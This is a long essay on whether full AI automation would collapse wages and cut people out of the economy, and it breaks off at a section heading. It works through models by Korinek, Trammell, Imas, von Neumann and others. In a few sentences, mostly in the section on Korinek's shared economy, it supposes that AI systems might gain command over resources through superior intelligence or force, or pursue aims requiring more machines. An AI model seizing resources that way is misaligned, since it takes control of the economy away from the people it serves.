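The speed of automation matters because investors need time to build machines, and more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages and output both keep growing if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. If AI takes over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but cannot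 do a long tail of others. Wages collapse, then begin to recover in about the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

New technology can also raise wages. Both models at first hold the general level of technology fixed. In the versions where AI also does research, each hour of work produces more and more, whether a machine or a person does it, and wages grow even as labour's share of income goes to zero.

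Scarce natural resources can push wages down as automation spreads. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow. Trammell illustrates the effect with a formula that sets output equal to the square root of all the work done by people and machines. If machines multiply the total work by 100, output rises only tenfold and the wage falls by 90%. He thinks this effect is weak at present because natural resources earn a small share of income. Barnett expects it to eventually outweigh the forces that raise wages, because technology must at some point reach physical limits and the supply of land will not increase.

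Trammell's post describes another way for wages to fall that doesn't require a shortage of land. Suppose capital can work either alone or as tools for people, and that labour and tools earn equal shares of what people produce with them. If capital working alone becomes ten times as productive, investors move capital out of tools until each remaining tool earns ten times as much as before. People keep only 1% of their tools, and their wages fall by 90% even though they are as able as ever. If the technology that helps people improves as fast as the technology that replaces them, wages rise instead.

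This mechanism means that premise 1 follows partly from premise 3, because what people can earn depends on how much capital investors leave them to work with. It also makes Restrepo's valley less reassuring, because workers there would need ploughs and lorries and would have to pay as much for them as the robot industry does. Wages below the cost of living are therefore a real possibility, but full automation alone does not guarantee them.

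### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the blogger Noah Smith imagines an amount of computing that can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. Using the computing for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less of other things than the AI does by providing it.

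A worker's pay depends partly on how much the AI that could replace her would earn elsewhere. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that an hour of AI work earns only $1 in its best use. A clinic can rent that hour for $1 and get five times the care she provides, so it will pay her at most 20 cents an hour. If engineering would pay her 5 cents, she still has a comparative advantage in medicine and gains by choosing it, but her wage is too low to live on. Korinek likewise notes that both sides gain from trade, but the terms can get much worse for one of them.

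Smith replies that a society with more AI is richer and wants more from it, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. Restrepo's basic model does not support this, because the price of computing in it falls and then levels off. Restrepo's version with automated research gives Smith's claim more support, because discoveries make every unit of computing more productive. Smith says that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. His argument requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of chips, and he worries that AI's owners could outbid people for energy.

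Steve Newman objects, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions it was made for. The textbook version leaves out the cost of trading. Suppose a person could add $3 an hour to an automated warehouse, but the owner would have to spend $4 an hour on lighting, insurance, checking for mistakes and slowing the robots down for safety. The owner would not take this worker even for free. Smith gives a similar account of horses. Their feed had become cheaper, but stables took up city land and grooms' time that people could use more profitably. Trading costs can therefore reduce the market value of someone's work to zero, even though the person can still do something useful.

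### Work that only a person can do

The wage ceiling does not apply to human-intrinsic goods, because a machine cannot supply the person that customers want. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas called this part of the economy the relational sector. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI system matched the best therapists in the world and knew the patient perfectly. In his model, replacing the human touch only takes more computing. That may be right for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but more computing cannot make a robot a substitute for a footballer when spectators want to watch a human.

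Society can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" if people still do them after machines could, and find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. They also model a government that holds back automation generally to raise wages as fast as possible. In this model, wages keep growing, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

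Trammell's essay for Forethought asks whether human-intrinsic goods could keep the labour share high, and begins with a case in which they do. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services that each person consumes, and let satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. If the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1 and prices match the satisfaction from one more unit, human services take 9% of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. At that point, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while the value of a concert hasn't changed.

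For this to happen in reality, people would have to tire of machine-made goods faster than the supply grew. The extra spending would have to go to human services rather than to anything else money can buy, and people would have to keep making time for those services. Trammell doubts that these conditions will hold for long.

His historical evidence is mostly about new products drawing spending away from older ones. Songs take a tiny share of spending today because people invented things like cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted instead that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on songs. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola has fallen from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other firms kept inventing new drinks, even though its maker controls the supply and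 many people are loyal to it. The whole US arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

The most direct evidence is a 2023 study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, cited by Trammell, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. That should have raised labour's share of income as the country grew richer, but the share fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital. The study covers labour-intensive goods in general, many of which people buy without caring who made them. It is weaker evidence about concerts and football, and Trammell grants that even an enormous effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi.

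Customers' limited time also restricts demand for human services. Going to the theatre takes an evening, and the audience gives up more by going as the alternatives improve. Trammell expects that rich passengers who prefer driverless taxis would refuse a human driver even if the ride were free. Demand for human childcare and nursing may fall less, because the customer often pays for a person to spend time with someone else.

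Very rich people also have other things to spend money on, including longer lives, lawsuits and scientific research. Some compete for status by hiring people, but others do it by owning rocket companies or topping the list of the world's richest. Trammell expects those who compete through investment to end up with an ever larger share of wealth, since they reinvest what others spend. Very little of that wealth would then go to hiring people such as singers.

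People who do find customers could still earn a good living, since a tiny share of an enormous output can pay well. But a few stars might earn most of that share. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car.

Human work of this kind also has market value only if someone with money wants it. In a town where hardly anyone earns a wage, a singer might fill the hall every night and still earn nothing unless her audience owned capital or received income from the state. A thousand rich owners who each hired ten musicians every evening would employ only 10,000 musicians. If AI systems controlled the money instead, even those jobs would depend on the systems having some reason to pay for human company.

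## Whether producers need human customers

A mining robot uses electricity and spare parts, but it does not buy shoes, holidays or packaged meals. Many people therefore expect an economy without wages to stall, because firms that replace their workers also lose them as customers. If they are right, premise 2 is false.

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines do most jobs, because wage earners are also the people who buy what firms sell. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier likewise expected an automated economy to shrink once most people could not afford what it could produce.

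### The 2028 scenario and its critics

The objection reached Wall Street in February 2026. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, is written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have laid off office workers and spent the savings on AI. The former workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and automate further to protect their profits. Citrini calls the output of such an economy "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people. Share prices fell the week the memo came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo might be part of the reason.

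Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied two days later with Frank Flight's *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight argues from the GDP formula that if output rises, at least one of the kinds of spending that make up GDP must rise too. Owners may spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them. According to Flight, a lasting slump would require rapid adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any investment opportunities and no limit on computing, all at once.

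Flight's formula rules out an economy in which output grows and nobody buys it, but not a slump, because purchases also equal output when both fall. The formula also doesn't show who the buyers are, since sales of machinery can make up for lost sales to households. Flight gives reasons to expect production to continue, which supports premise 2, but people could still end up with much less of what the economy produces.

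In one example from Citrini's scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Businesses that depend on consumers suffer because the economy is short of customers, but firms that sell to other firms do well. Chipmakers report record sales, and data-centre construction continues. The company in the example has still cut its total spending by $15 million a year, and the depth of the slump depends on what happens to that money.

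Growth without rising wages also has a historical precedent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that one analyst compared the scenario to the "Engels' pause", economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. But British workers still had wages to spend, so the episode is only weak evidence about an economy that pays almost no wages.

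### How a fall in spending could shrink output

Alex Imas worked out the conditions for a slump in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026). The essay begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, because fish are now cheap. When machines take over the coconut picking too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

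Imas then puts this into a model in which firms produce only what they can sell. Households spend a baseline amount B whatever their income, plus a fraction m of the income they receive. Output Y therefore equals B + mY, which gives

Y = B / (1 − m)

If workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%, the share spent across the whole economy is m = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), where s is labour's share of income. Imas assumes that AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40, because people soon have enough toasters and cars.

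| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Baseline spending | 38 | 40 |
| Fraction of income spent (m) | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Output | 100 | about 52 |
| Workers' income | 60 | about 3 |
| Owners' income | 40 | about 50 |

Output falls by almost half even though the economy can produce more than ever. Most of the income now goes to people who spend little of it, so each purchase leads to less further spending. To keep output at 100, baseline spending would have to double, to about 77.

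This result depends on owners already having nearly everything they want. If owners spent 90% of any extra income, as workers do, moving income from workers to owners would not reduce total spending.

Whether producers need human customers also depends on what happens to the money that owners save. In the basic model, that money disappears. At an output of 100, households would buy goods worth 63.5 after the change. If investors bought machines with the other 36.5, output would not fall. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until someone finds it worthwhile to borrow the money and invest it.

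Imas therefore adds investment to the model, at 15% of output before AI. With output at 100, consumption is then 85, so baseline spending has to be 23. Keeping output at 100 after the change would require investment of more than 50% of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many new profitable investments appear. If interest rates cannot fall far enough, firms invest less because they expect weak sales, which weakens sales further. Output settles at about 37, which is 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15).

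Half of output is a lot to invest, but China has invested more than 40% of its output in most years since 2004. Full automation might also provide the profitable investments that Imas's example lacks, if robots can build more robots that earn a good return. The predictions of a slump and of a machine economy therefore differ on whether investors will spend the savings on machines or leave them uninvested.

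Imas considers an actual contraction unlikely. The labour share would probably fall more slowly and by less. People keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and cosmetic surgery, and rich owners might spend heavily on extending their lives. Savings could fund new products for those who still have money. Governments would probably act before output shrank, for example by setting up a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen.

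Even a smaller fall in the labour share can reduce output. With baseline spending at 40, output drops below 100 once the labour share falls below 57%. Imas's conclusion therefore depends mainly on new wants, new investment and government action, any of which could keep output up.

An automated economy could also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which young people save part of their wages to live on when they are old. As software becomes more durable, firms need fewer programmers to write it. Wages fall, the young save less, and the economy gradually runs short of capital. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. When people save a much larger part of their wages, the same technology makes them permanently better off.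 Owners who reinvested most of their profits would prevent this kind of decline.

### Whether owners would suffer too

A slump would give owners a reason to restore their customers' incomes only if the owners lost out too. In Imas's figures they lose little or nothing. In the basic model, the owners' income rises from 40 to about 50 while output falls by half, because they receive 95% of what is left. The owners on the island eat as much as before. In the version with investment, the owners' income falls from 40 to about 36, which would give them some reason to act, but they lose much less than the workers.

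Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a case in which everybody loses. Suppose ten firms share a market, and each can replace $10 of human work with a machine that costs $6. The worker who loses the $10 replaces a quarter of it with other income and would have spent 80% of the rest on the ten firms' products, so the firms' combined sales fall by $6. The firm that installed the machine saves $4 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 60 cents, so it gains $3.40. But when all ten firms do the same, each saves $4 and loses $6 in sales. Every firm can foresee this, but none gains by holding back alone.

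The outcome changes when machines become very cheap. If a machine costs 50 cents, each firm saves $9.50 and loses $6 in sales, so all ten gain. Workers cannot spend more of their wages at the firms than the firms pay them, so eliminating a $10 wage costs the firms at most $10 in sales. Paying people so that they will buy a firm's products is a poor way to make money once the firm no longer needs their work. High installation costs could still leave the firms worse off, but otherwise this trap is most dangerous to owners when machines are only somewhat cheaper than people. Premise 1 describes a later stage, when machines are much cheaper.

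Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the real problem to be worse than in their model, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. They also show that the losses shrink if owners spend some of their profits in the same market. But the model covers only one industry and leaves out what happens to the $6 each firm pays for its machine. The machine's manufacturer receives that money and can spend it on steel, electricity and more machines.

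### Companies that supply each other

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines two companies that could stay in business by selling only to each other. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will accept the other's product as payment.

Alexander gives no figures, but simple ones show how the arrangement would work. Suppose each robot yields 2 tonnes of steel a year, a new robot takes 4 tonnes, and a tenth of the robots wear out every year. A steel company with 100 robots produces 200 tonnes and trades them to the robot company for 50 new robots. Ten old robots wear out, so it starts the next year with 140. The stock grows by 40% a year, reaching about 2,900 robots after ten years, without anyone outside the two companies buying anything.

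A robot is also a good investment by this standard. It takes 4 tonnes of steel to build and yields 2 tonnes a year. Setting aside 0.4 tonnes for wear leaves 1.6 tonnes, a return of 40%. An owner of 100 robots can choose to sell any amount up to 160 of the 200 tonnes they make each year, to pay for meals and houses, and still have 100 robots. If the owner sold only 100 tonnes, the stock would grow by 15% a year.

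Real mines also need energy, land, computing, spare parts and other inputs, each with its own suppliers. Alexander did not know whether a complete economy could form such a loop, but he pointed out that a single loop would be enough.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann analysed economies of this kind in the 1930s. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (reprinted 1971) starts from the observation that people make goods largely out of other goods, and that production can be circular, as when steel is used to build the machines that make steel.

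Von Neumann described an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs over a fixed period, and looked for the fastest rate at which the whole economy could keep growing. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that this rate is the largest growth factor ρ for which the total output of every good is at least ρ times the amount used as input. The good with the lowest ratio of output to input sets the limit, so ten times as much steel is little use to an economy with no additional robots.

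Suppose that building a robot takes a year, so that steel from one year becomes robots in the next. If R is the number of robots and S the tonnes of steel in stock, then

next year's R = 0.9R + S/4

next year's S = 2R

If robots and steel both grow by a factor of ρ each year, the equations combine into ρ² = 0.9ρ + 0.5, which gives ρ ≈ 1.29. The delay cuts growth from 40% to 29% a year. The balanced mix is 100 robots and about 155 tonnes of steel, which become 129 robots and 200 tonnes a year later. If the economy started with 100 robots but only 100 tonnes of steel, it would have 115 robots a year later instead of 129.

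Prices can also form in the model without any consumers. The robot company and the steel company earn the same return only if a robot sells for about 5.15 tonnes of steel, which covers the 4 tonnes used to make it plus a year's return of 29%. In von Neumann's equilibrium, the interest rate equals the growth rate, and relative prices stay constant as the economy expands.

People appear in the model only as part of production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. Workers eat what they need to keep working, and their food is an input, like fuel. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares their position to that of draft animals, and adds that the owners consume nothing and save all their income. Von Neumann made these assumptions to simplify the mathematics, not to predict how people would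 live. But if robots replace the workers and electricity replaces their food, the equations keep the same form.

He also assumed unlimited supplies of labour and land. Robots would make the assumption about labour more realistic, since factories could build more workers, but they would not increase the amount of land.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applies the model to real industries. The paper uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If AI could do all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double roughly every year. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods going to people. At present, people consume about four-fifths of output.

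In an earlier, more technical essay, *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), Binder tested how far the result depends on cheap robots and computing. Even if both cost ten times as much as in the central estimate, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running as they do now. Its output would shift towards machinery, metals and other heavy industry, and away from consumer goods and services. These calculations are good evidence that machine production could sustain itself on a large scale if AI and robots can do the work. They measure what the economy could physically produce, but don't show whether anyone would choose to run it this way.

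### Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg

Marxist economists argued about that choice long before anyone could build such machines. Karl Marx divided the economy into industries that make means of production, such as machines and coal, and industries that make consumer goods. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky used this division to argue that capitalism could expand even while people's consumption fell. A machine-builder can sell to a coal mine, which can sell to a steelworks, which can sell to the machine-builder. As long as investors expand these industries in the right proportions, each provides a market for the others. He attributed crises to wrong proportions, such as too many machines for the available coal.

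In 1905 he took this to its extreme by supposing that machines had replaced every worker except one. That worker could run all the machinery to make new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. Capital would keep growing even though the working class had disappeared.

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg objected that capitalists who build machines only to build more machines are producing to no purpose, and she compared the process to a merry-go-round turning in thin air. She also doubted that capitalists could find enough buyers among themselves. She thought they could turn their growing surplus into money only by selling to people outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies.

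The steel and robot companies are a counterexample to Luxemburg's argument about buyers. The steel company buys all 50 new robots with steel it has produced, so the two companies don't need peasants or colonies as buyers. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin similarly argued against her in 1924 that capitalists can buy additional machines from one another, and that the extra workers they hire can buy additional consumer goods. But he also rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's idea that production could become independent of consumption.

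Luxemburg's complaint about purpose is harder to answer. The equations give the number of robots to build and the value of each in steel, but they don't explain why anyone would want 2,900 robots. Von Neumann avoided the problem by assuming that owners save everything. Tugan-Baranovsky's capitalists still received consumer goods, so a few people benefited even in his extreme example.

### Korinek's shared economy

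Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) gives people and machines the same role in its equations and uses the term "absorption" for both human consumption and investment in machines. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes him as saying that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same". People and machines also both contribute to production and can grow in number.

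If Xₕ is everything that people absorb and Xₘ is everything that machines absorb, the two must add up to total output:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

F is the production function. Lₕ and Lₘ are the quantities of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. If output is 100, the equation balances when people absorb 80 and machines absorb 20, and it still balances when people absorb nothing and machines absorb all 100.

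Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for the combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy could sustain. Machines with low productivity compete with people for resources. A robot that produced 0.3 tonnes of steel a year but needed 0.4 tonnes for its replacement would leave less for people. More productive machines can support people. The robots in the earlier example each produce 1.6 tonnes a year more than they use, so if a person needed goods worth 0.8 tonnes a year, each robot could support two people.

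The frontier includes points with no people. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

This conclusion holds only if machines can perform every necessary task. In today's economy, output would soon fall to zero if people did no work (Lₕ = 0), because they still repair power lines, drive many of the lorries and run the mines. If machines could do all the necessary work, no law of accounting or economics would require a human customer, so an economy without human consumers would be possible.

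Korinek says an economy's position on the frontier depends on command over resources. Machines might gain that command within the property system, by starting with some wealth and accumulating more, or outside it, through superior intelligence or force. His equation does not determine the position, and it is equally consistent with an economy in which people own all the machines and spend the proceeds on themselves.

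### Possible and likely

Alexander concluded that closed loops would form only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other companies. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, but every chain of sales still led back to a person. Someone rich enough could pay for a loop of steel and robots, but Alexander saw no reason to want one.

He mentions two sellers' pricing programs that drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Each program set its price based on the other's, and nothing in either program stopped the increases. This shows that automated systems can respond to each other in ways nobody intended. But the programs only changed a number on a web page. An accidental loop of mines and factories would need thousands of physical deliveries, so its owners would have plenty of time to notice.

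Alexander took a slower kind of accident more seriously. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the nearest consumer, and each layer directed 99% of its effort to what the next layer needed, only about 37% of the original effort would serve the consumer. Real supply chains correct many such errors because customers refuse goods that don't suit them. They might correct fewer if AI systems bought the goods as well as making them.

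His historical argument explains how companies begin, but a company need not keep its original customers. In another of Alexander's examples, a company starts by supplying batteries for suburban parents' cars and ends up supplying them for lorries that carry raw materials between factories. It can make this change by accepting the orders that pay best, without ever deciding to abandon consumers.

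Those orders still have to come from somewhere. A reader of Binder's technical essay asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy grew as fast as the calculations allow. Another reader replied that someone building automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling them whether or not the native animals wanted the products. This did not convince the first reader, who had asked about a world in which people stayed in control. The second reader showed again that the growth is possible, but assumed a builder who wants more factories.

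The steel company's annual surplus of 160 tonnes could go to meals, houses or more robots, so somebody has to keep wanting more robots. Alexander is right that few people would want a loop for its own sake. But a human owner might still want its earnings, and reinvest them to consume more later or to outdo a rival. An AI system in control of the company might have aims that require more machines.

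Premise 2 requires only that firms can stay in business when most of their buyers are other firms that run on machines, which is much less than a closed loop. Suppose the owner of the steel company sells 20 of the 200 tonnes each year to live in luxury and exchanges the other 180 for robots. The stock of robots grows by 35% a year, and nine-tenths of the steel goes into machines. Every chain of sales may still lead back to a person, as Alexander expected, but that person can be the owner, so the company doesn't need customers among the people it used to employ.

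An economy with no human customers is therefore possible if machines can do all the work, but it is likely only if whoever controls the surplus keeps reinvesting all of it. An economy with a few rich human customers is much easier to imagine, because it requires only that owners reinvest most of their profits and that other people have little to spend.

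## Where investors put money when people own the capital

Owners will keep reinvesting most of their profits only if doing so gets them something they want. Suppose people own every machine, mine and power station, and AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Every dollar of profit then belongs to a person, who can spend or reinvest it. If premise 3 holds in this world, investors favour AI and robots for human reasons, without any machine having aims of its own.

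Investors care whether customers can pay, as they do with pensioners, so they will not desert people simply because people are unproductive.

### How returns become equal

As the factory example showed, investors move money from meals to joints until both earn the same return. How much capital each business ends up with depends on how much its customers spend.

Suppose machines do all the work, so that everything customers pay goes to the owners of capital. The economy has $1,000 million of capital. People spend $30 million a year on meals, and mining companies spend $70 million on robot joints. Total income is $100 million, a return of 10%, and both businesses earn that return only if $300 million of the capital is in meals and $700 million is in joints. If people's spending falls to $10 million and the mining companies' spending rises to $90 million, the capital in meals shrinks to $100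 million. If neither amount changes, the capital in meals stays at $300 million however capable the robots become.

People can also lose out for a while without spending less. If they still spend $30 million but orders for joints jump to $170 million, the return doubles to 20% and only $150 million of capital stays in meals. The same money then buys fewer meals. If owners build more capital until the total reaches $2,000 million, the return falls back to 10% and the capital in meals recovers to $300 million. In the short run, investment in goods for people depends on people's share of all spending.

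*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses the same rule to explain how workers can lose their tools to robots, as in the earlier example.

The mining companies have human owners too. When a company orders $70 million of joints, its owners have chosen not to take that money as dividends and spend it on themselves. If people own everything, the division of capital between machines and goods for people therefore depends on how much of their income owners consume rather than save.

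### How much owners would save

Economists have a very simple model of an economy without workers, in which output equals the capital stock K multiplied by a constant A. University of Copenhagen's *AK and reduced-form AK models. Consumption taxation. Distributive politics* (2016) presents it as "a fully automatized economy", and warns that it is a thought experiment. Because no shortage of workers ever holds the machines back, the return on capital stays the same however much capital there is. In Johns Hopkins University's *The Rebelo AK Growth Model*, which leaves out wear and tear, owners save a constant share of their income:

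share saved = (r − ρ) / (θ × r)

Here r is the return on capital and ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2%, an owner gives satisfaction a year from now about 2% less weight than the same satisfaction today. Lecture notes from Reed College attribute this lower weight either to innate impatience or to the chance that something will prevent the later satisfaction.

The last term, θ, is the curvature of the owner's utility, which is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she consumes more. When her consumption doubles, an extra dollar gives her half as much satisfaction as before if θ is 1, which economists call "log utility", and a quarter as much if θ is 2. High curvature makes people want smooth consumption, because a dollar adds much more satisfaction in a poor year than in a rich one.

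With a discount rate of 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Return | Curvature | Income consumed | Income reinvested | Yearly growth in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 40% | 60% | 3% |
| 50% | 1 | 4% | 96% | 48% |
| 5% | 2 | 70% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 52% | 48% | 24% |

An owner with $1 million and log utility consumes 2% of her wealth, or $20,000 a year, whatever return she earns. That is 40% of her income at a 5% return and 4% at a 50% return. A higher return gives her a reason to save more, because each dollar saved will buy more later, and a reason to spend more now, because she will be richer anyway. With log utility these reasons cancel out, and she reinvests all the extra income. With a curvature of 2, the reason to spend is stronger, and her consumption rises from $35,000 at a 5% return to $260,000 at a 50% return.

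Whether most output goes into machines therefore depends heavily on the curvature, θ. As returns rise, the share of income that owners save approaches 1/θ, so they never save more than half if their curvature is 2, or more than a quarter if it is 4. Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of output, so a curvature of 4 would leave the split between saving and consumption hardly different from today's.

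Real owners differ in how much they save. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more of it than wage earners do, so automation would raise saving by moving income to them. They also cite work on economies where retired people hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

Over time, however, the most patient owners come to hold most of the capital. Suppose every owner earns 50% a year, one family with log utility starts with 1% of all capital, and everyone else has a utility curvature of 2. The family's capital grows by 48% a year and everyone else's by 24%. The family owns half of all capital after about 19 years and 99% after 40. The share of output that people consume falls from 52% to about 4%, although nobody's preferences have changed and everybody consumes more each year. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of selection once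 wages no longer matter, because an heir who squanders a fortune could never earn it back.

A 50% return lasting 40 years is an extreme assumption, though, since land or minerals could run short long before then.

### Machines that wear out

Much of the investment in machines only replaces old ones. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which equipment wears out faster the more automated it is. As automation rises from zero to 0.25 on the model's scale, replacement rises from 11% to 22% of output, and consumption falls from 89% to 74%. Output also shrinks, so people consume about a quarter less.

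Faster wear could greatly increase the share of output that goes into machines. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that the chips used to run AI lose about 30% of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10% for capital in general. If all capital wore out at 30% a year, every $100 of capital would have to produce $35 a year to leave a return of 5%. An owner with log utility would spend $30 on replacements, add $3 of new machines and consume $2. About 94% of output would go into machines, even though the return was ordinary and nobody was especially keen to accumulate.

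### Who pays for the first machines

Owners can reinvest only what they earn, so early in the transition they may also need workers' savings to fund automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which income from machines pays for all further automation. Before that point, rapid layoffs can reduce the workers' savings that help fund automation.

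Suppose output is 100 and further automation costs 25 a year. Owners save half their income and workers save a tenth. If workers receive 60, they save 6 and owners save 20, so paying for automation still requires some of the workers' savings. If output then falls to 90 and workers' share drops to 40%, owners receive 54 and save 27. Owners can now finance automation alone even though the economy has shrunk, because a larger share of income goes to owners, who save more of what they receive.

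The example holds the cost of automation fixed, whereas Edhan and Hellman require owners' savings to keep up with a rising cost. Their result makes premise 3 more plausible, since investors could fund the machines that replace workers even if the workers were not prosperous. But breakaway concerns only whether owners can pay for the machines, and the owners in the example could spend the 27 on holidays instead.

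### Postponement and abandonment

In every row of the saving table, consumption grows each year. Even the owner who reinvests 96% of her income doubles her consumption about every 17 months. She starts at $20,000 a year while an owner with a curvature of 2 starts at $260,000, but after about 11 years she consumes more than he does. She builds machines now so that she can consume more later. People lose in relative terms, since so little of the year's output reaches them as goods, but they are getting richer very fast.

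Owners stop postponing consumption when the return on new machines falls low enough. An owner with log utility consumes half her income if the return drops to 4%, and all of it if the return drops to 2%. If a shortage of land or energy eventually pushed returns down, owners would shift their income from building machines to consumption.

In abandonment, by contrast, owners build capital that will never fund anyone's consumption. The University of Copenhagen's notes give a precise test for what they call over-saving. At a 5% return, our owner with log utility plans to consume $20,000 in the first year and 3% more each year after that, which uses the full value of her $1 million. If she starts at $19,000 instead, $950,000 is enough to fund the plan for ever. The other $50,000 grows at 5% a year and never buys her or her heirs anything. Because it grows faster than the rest, it makes up half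 the fortune after about 147 years and eventually nearly all of it. Slight underspending, if heirs continue it, can therefore leave almost a whole economy devoted to machines that serve nobody's consumption.

Some evidence about very rich people conflicts with Trammell and Patel's assumption, made in discussing taxes, that "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, concludes that the richest households save more than they would if they were saving only for their own or their heirs' later consumption. The simplest explanation that fits the facts is that they value wealth for itself, or for the power and status that unspent wealth brings. Such an owner gets what he wants from the machines, but other people benefit only if he sells them something, employs them, pays tax or gives money away.

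High returns could also lead ordinary savers to put off spending indefinitely. With a curvature of 0.9, an owner facing a 5% return saves 67% of her income. At a 50% return, the formula gives a saving rate of 107%, which is impossible. She would always gain by waiting another year, so she never starts spending. At that return, the same is true of any saver with a curvature below 0.96, which is just below log utility. People who know they will die are unlikely to follow such a plan, but a family trust or a foundation might.

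Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to end up in such institutions because the institutions can stop heirs from spending it. US law generally requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earns 50% and spends 5% still grows by 45%. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could also set a minimum rate of spending for individuals, which would force them to spend some of what they would otherwise keep saving.

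Some owners could want unlimited capital for purposes other than ordinary consumption. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell imagines a utilitarian who can turn each unit of capital into a happy artificial mind. She never has enough, because she values the thousandth mind as much as the first. People would still be in charge, and capital would still serve a person's wants, but very little of it would go to goods for people.

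### Rivalry between owners

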